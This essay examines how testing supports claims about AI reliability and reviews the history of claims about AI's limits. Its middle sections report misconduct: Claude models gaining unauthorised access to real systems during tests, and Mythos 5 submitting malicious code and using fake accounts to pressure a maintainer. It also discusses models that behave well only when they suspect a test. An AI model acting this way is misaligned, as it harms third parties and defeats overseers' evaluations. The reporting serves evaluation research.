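Most evidence about current models comes from tests. If a system fails each trial with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent.

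Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is easy. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes about three billion. At one minute per trial, that would take one copy of the model about 5,700 years, or 10,000 copies about seven months. Even that failure rate might be too high. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, at one catastrophic failure per billion decisions, would fail every 11.6 days.

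The bound also depends on three conditions. The trials must be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand trials. The testers must notice every failure. And the trials must come from the same distribution as the situations in which the system will be used.

Testers don't always notice failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a valid failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign that the model had internet access.

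A difference between testing and use can be a worse problem. Suppose a model always fails in one unusual situation, which comes up in one in 10,000 tests on average. There is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 tests will not include that situation, in which case the model will appear to fail less than once in a thousand trials. If the situation makes up a tenth of real use, the model will fail 10 per cent of the time.

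### Models that suspect a test

Testers can try to make their trials resemble real use, but this becomes harder if the model can tell the difference. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it could pass three billion trials and testers would still not know how it behaves otherwise.

The opposite can also happen. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according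 to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

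XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training would be a reassuring explanation, but if the models behaved well because they recognised the test, the improvement might not carry over to real use.

AISI encountered the same problem when it tested whether models sabotage safety research. Two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never attempted sabotage unprompted. AISI called this encouraging but not sufficient, because the models may have detected that they were being tested and because the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

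Anthropic tries to measure a model's awareness of being tested by examining its internal activity as well as its words. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the forum user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

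### How much assurance is enough

Testing alone does not establish very low failure rates in other fields either. Aviation rules require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not demonstrate such reliability for software. Besides testing, regulators rely on design analysis, backup systems, strict development procedures and investigation of every accident.

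Backup safeguards can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a thousand. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in a billion, and testers can check each safeguard with a few thousand trials. Independence is the weakest assumption here, especially if the safeguards are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

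Nobody understands the inside of a large language model as well as aircraft engineers understand how their components fail. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which an aircraft part does not. Current methods therefore do not provide assurance comparable to aviation's for uses in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

Better methods might provide adequate assurance that an AI system is aligned. Researchers are working on ways to read a model's internal states, prove properties of the software that limits what a model can do, and monitor models during use. None of these methods has to work for every possible program. Showing that adequate assurance will never be possible would require an argument that also covers systems designed to be checked, and Rice's theorem does not provide one.

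## How the wider record of claims about AI's limits has turned out

Eight arguments are too few to show how claims about AI's limits usually turn out. People have also listed such claims, bet on them and compared forecasts with what happened. These records include more claims, but someone chose which ones to include in each.

### Turing's list

The best-known early list of claimed limits is in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that critics would grant that machines might do everything mentioned so far, but insist that no machine would ever do X, and he gave sixteen examples of X.

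Turing thought people seldom had an argument for these claims and mostly generalised from experience. Someone sees thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The sample is large but lacks variety. He attributed many of the apparent limits to small memories, since until shortly before 1950 few machines could store even a thousand digits.

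| Items on the list | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make mistakes; learn from experience; use words properly; do something really new | Met |
| Be resourceful; have initiative | Met, sometimes when nobody wanted it |
| Make someone fall in love with it | Met, by users' own accounts |
| Be the subject of its own thought | Met if it means reasoning about its own program; untestable if it means self-awareness |
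| Tell right from wrong; have a sense of humour | Partly met |
| Have as much diversity of behaviour as a man | Not met, mainly because of physical work |
| Be kind; be friendly; fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream | Untestable if they require feelings |
| Be beautiful | A matter of taste |

Some of these verdicts can be disputed. The proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 were new by any ordinary standard, but a critic could say that "really new" means a new kind of idea. Claude Mythos 5 showed unwanted initiative in AISI's hacking exercise. It often attacked in cases where, when asked, it said an attack would do harm, so it could tell right from wrong without acting on it. Some users of the companion chatbot Replika have said they were in love with it, and many grieved in 2023 when the company changed how the chatbot behaved.

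Turing also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things seldom impressed the critics, who thought any mechanical method was too lowly to count. No demonstration can refute a claim defended this way, because it is no longer about what machines do.

He himself predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation, but no program managed this by then. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test with GPT-4.5. When they told the model to play a particular kind of person, questioners took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

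### Dreyfus on chess and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI research in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He had much to criticize. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1965 chess programs still played badly. *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) includes their prediction among its failed forecasts.

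Dreyfus saw researchers repeatedly succeed on simple problems, make large claims, and then get stuck. He attributed this to how their programs worked. A strong chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before working out any moves, and a reader uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. The programs instead had to search through explicit alternatives or apply explicit rules. In Dreyfus's view, they depended on the false assumption that everything a person knows can be broken down into separate facts that hold regardless of context.

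In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to MacHack, a chess program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said afterwards that he had only described the programs of the time. That was true of his remarks on chess, but his 1965 paper also suggested that for digital computers "the boundary may be near". Asked what could now be done, Dreyfus answered, "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." He looked to non-digital machines for the long run.

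The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, so it didn't play as Dreyfus said people do. He may have been right about how people play, but a machine didn't have to play that way to win.

Dreyfus's claims about rules have held up better. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as facts and rules. His team entered millions of them over the following decades without producing anything close to general intelligence. The systems that eventually handled ambiguous language well were neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules people write. This fits Dreyfus's view of rules, although the networks run on digital computers.

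*AI prediction case study 2* presents part of a 2014 journal article in which Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh review famous AI predictions. They found Dreyfus's criticisms remarkably prescient, and thought he went wrong mainly by pushing them to extremes. Dreyfus later said he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but the reviewers give this no weight because his 1965 text suggests otherwise. They add that people had good reason to doubt him at the time, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts, and such outsiders are usually wrong.

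### Marcus's bets

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has put his doubts in a form that others can score. In 2022 Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
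- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two, and later specified that one system must do them all. Musk did not reply.

The cooking task is the furthest from being met. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recently told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use is anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person. The proof task looks the closest. AI systems have now produced very large proofs in Lean, but these were of new results, and the task is to translate any published proof into Lean. Whether the other three have been met depends on how strictly one reads them. For example, agents can write programs of more than 10,000 lines, but the task requires the code to be bug-free, a standard that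 professional programmers also miss.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a longer list in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will win if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list keeps four of the 2022 tasks, drops cooking, and adds:

- writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations;
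- learning almost any new video game within hours;
- writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases;
- writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize;
- writing screenplays that could win an Oscar;
- making scientific discoveries that could win a Nobel Prize.

Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two of the tasks, so it must succeed on at least one of the three prize-level ones. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters put his chances at 17 per cent in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The site's forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would meet more than two of the 2022 challenges before 2030, which suggests they thought the prize-level tasks were much harder.

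Marcus had also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts about that year, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and wrote this before most of that autumn's results in mathematics. A panel of judges will decide the bet, and two of their harder questions will be whether a famous proof counts as a Nobel-level scientific discovery and how much human help is too much.

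These are claims about what AI will not do by a certain date. Marcus wrote in 2022 that unusual situations, the main weakness of current methods, were not "a literally unsolvable problem". But according to Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Marcus has also made the stronger claim that language models would never deliver what companies had promised of AI agents. Newport describes an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to select a menu option on a property website. That supports the claim that agents were not ready in 2025, but one bad year is weak evidence that language models will never deliver what was promised.

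### Whether language models can plan

In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They gave models problems in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, much like one of the puzzles later used in *The Illusion of Thinking*. A disguised version kept the rules but changed the words, so that picking up a block became "attack". A model that had only absorbed text about blocks would fail it. The table gives the share of problems that models solved in this group's tests.

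| Model | Tested in | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (instruction-trained) | 2022 | about 5% | under 5% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 35% | under 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 63% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 98% | 53% |

The title described GPT-3 fairly. The flat second column suggests that the later rise in the first could have come from familiarity with block puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, broke that pattern, but it still solved only about a quarter of a set of longer problems and often offered a plan when none existed. A conventional planning program solved all the solvable problems in a fraction of a second each.

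Kambhampati and colleagues called o1 a large reasoning model and treated it as a different kind of system. They had already given a reason for this distinction, though it may look like a way of rescuing the claim. Earlier in 2024 they had argued that language models cannot plan by themselves, partly because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. That reasoning, like the theorems about a single pass through a transformer, doesn't apply to a model that writes out its steps first. It was a mistake to treat a result about direct answers as a limit on everything built from language models.

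By late 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models.

### A survey on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

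The respondents were judging current approaches, not whether machines can ever reach general intelligence. Their judgment is also hard to score because they may have understood "current approaches" differently. Someone who took it to mean pretraining on more text could say that reinforcement learning has proved them right. If they included the first reasoning models, which were then a few months old, they made a bolder forecast that could still turn out to be wrong. The answers are useful evidence of what the field believed in early 2025, but the respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all AI researchers.

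### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
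| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

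Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's forecasts for the two tests in the table were higher than most but still far too low. Todd had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium-class problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

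Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Most people expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The 18 months also followed an acceleration that many forecasters had not yet recognised as lasting, so this period does not show that people always underestimate AI.

Taylor reached the opposite verdict on public predictions about 2025, most of which overestimated what AI would do. The two reviews are compatible because many of Todd's figures come from a panel in which sceptics and enthusiasts answered the same questions, while Taylor gathered predictions that people had volunteered. As Taylor points out, people who make striking predictions about next year tend to expect a lot. Even in Todd's period, a bold enough forecast could overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI passes human ability within a few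 years, included many measurable predictions. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

### The kinds of limit that sceptics have in mind

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they imply. The table gives the five kinds with some of the examples.

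| Kind of limit | What it would mean | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No ordinary computer could produce human-level language | Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything; Penrose's argument |
| Complexity | A computer could do it, but it would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| Learnability | A fast enough program exists, but models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem; LeCun's argument that models lack a picture of how the world works |
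| Representation | This type of model could not hold the necessary mechanism, whatever its training | The comparison of models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Producing human language is not a computation at all | Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't lead to meaning |

The frame problem is working out which of one's many beliefs an action affects and which can safely be ignored. In general this is intractable, but people don't solve it perfectly either, so Guerzhoy counts Fodor's argument only as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Guerzhoy takes it to compare language models with n-gram models, which choose each word using only a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs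 may lie too far back. A transformer can look back at everything in its input, so the comparison understates what it can represent.

One argument can belong to several kinds. In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in The New York Times that ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John won't talk to people. Guerzhoy classes this as a claim about representation, and readers who tried the sentence soon reported that ChatGPT understood it. Chomsky and his co-authors also wrote in the article that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking. This claim is testable if it means a model couldn't produce sensible moral reasoning. If it means the result wouldn't be real moral thinking, it is a constitutive claim like Searle's, which Guerzhoy puts under category errors.

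Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments come down to learnability, including some that seem to make stronger claims. For example, LeCun says that language models lack a model of the world, but he gives no proof that a network couldn't contain one. That leaves only the claim that training on text will not produce one. Whether that is true depends on the data, the training method and the amount of each, all of which developers keep changing.

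The finding depends partly on how Guerzhoy interprets the claims. If a sceptic says that models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy treats this by default as a claim about learnability, reasoning that large enough networks can represent almost anything. Sceptics who meant a limit of the architecture might object. Guerzhoy's other finding, which doesn't depend on that rule, is that even the arguments that can be stated mathematically are far from proved, usually because nobody can define the relevant human ability precisely enough, or because the known results concern only the hardest cases.

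### What the record can prove

The record doesn't show that sceptics are usually wrong, or that the next one will be, because a single success can refute the claim that machines will never do something, but no event can prove it. A success would also confirm the opposite claim, that machines will do it some day, which no failure so far can rule out. Dated forecasts avoid this problem because they turn out right or wrong by a set date.

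The claims people remember are a biased sample, because refutations make news while true claims produce no event to report. Suppose sceptics make 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and machines have so far refuted 10 of the 20 false ones. A list of famous claims with known outcomes would then contain 10 failures and no successes, although most of the claims were true. People also stop thinking of sound claims as scepticism. Turing's theorem on the halting problem is an impossibility claim that has held since 1936, but people rarely list it among predictions about AI.

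Critics of scepticism often treat a claim that AI cannot yet do something as a claim that it never will. But Valmeekam and colleagues included the word "still" in their title, and Marcus attached dates to his challenges. Some sceptics invite the confusion by moving from the first kind of claim to the second, as Dreyfus did between his remarks on chess and his view of digital computers. Others reword a claim after it proves false. This can be reasonable if the rewording identifies the assumption that failed, but if sceptics take each success to show only that the task never required intelligence, their claim no longer predicts anything.

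Optimists have the same habits. Marcus points out that Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 made a similar prediction for the end of 2027. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled forecasts and counts one as a success, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include the prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions can't be used to estimate one because it collects only predictions that failed or are still open.

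Experts have not reliably predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 95 such predictions made between 1950 and 2012. The experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's, and over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

It also matters who does the scoring. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as having come true. Marcus may be right, but people tend to mark their own work generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil commissioned an assessment of his 1999 predictions for 2009 and scored 102 out of 108. Armstrong and his co-authors gave Kurzweil's predictions to nine volunteers, who judged 42 per cent of them true or weakly true.
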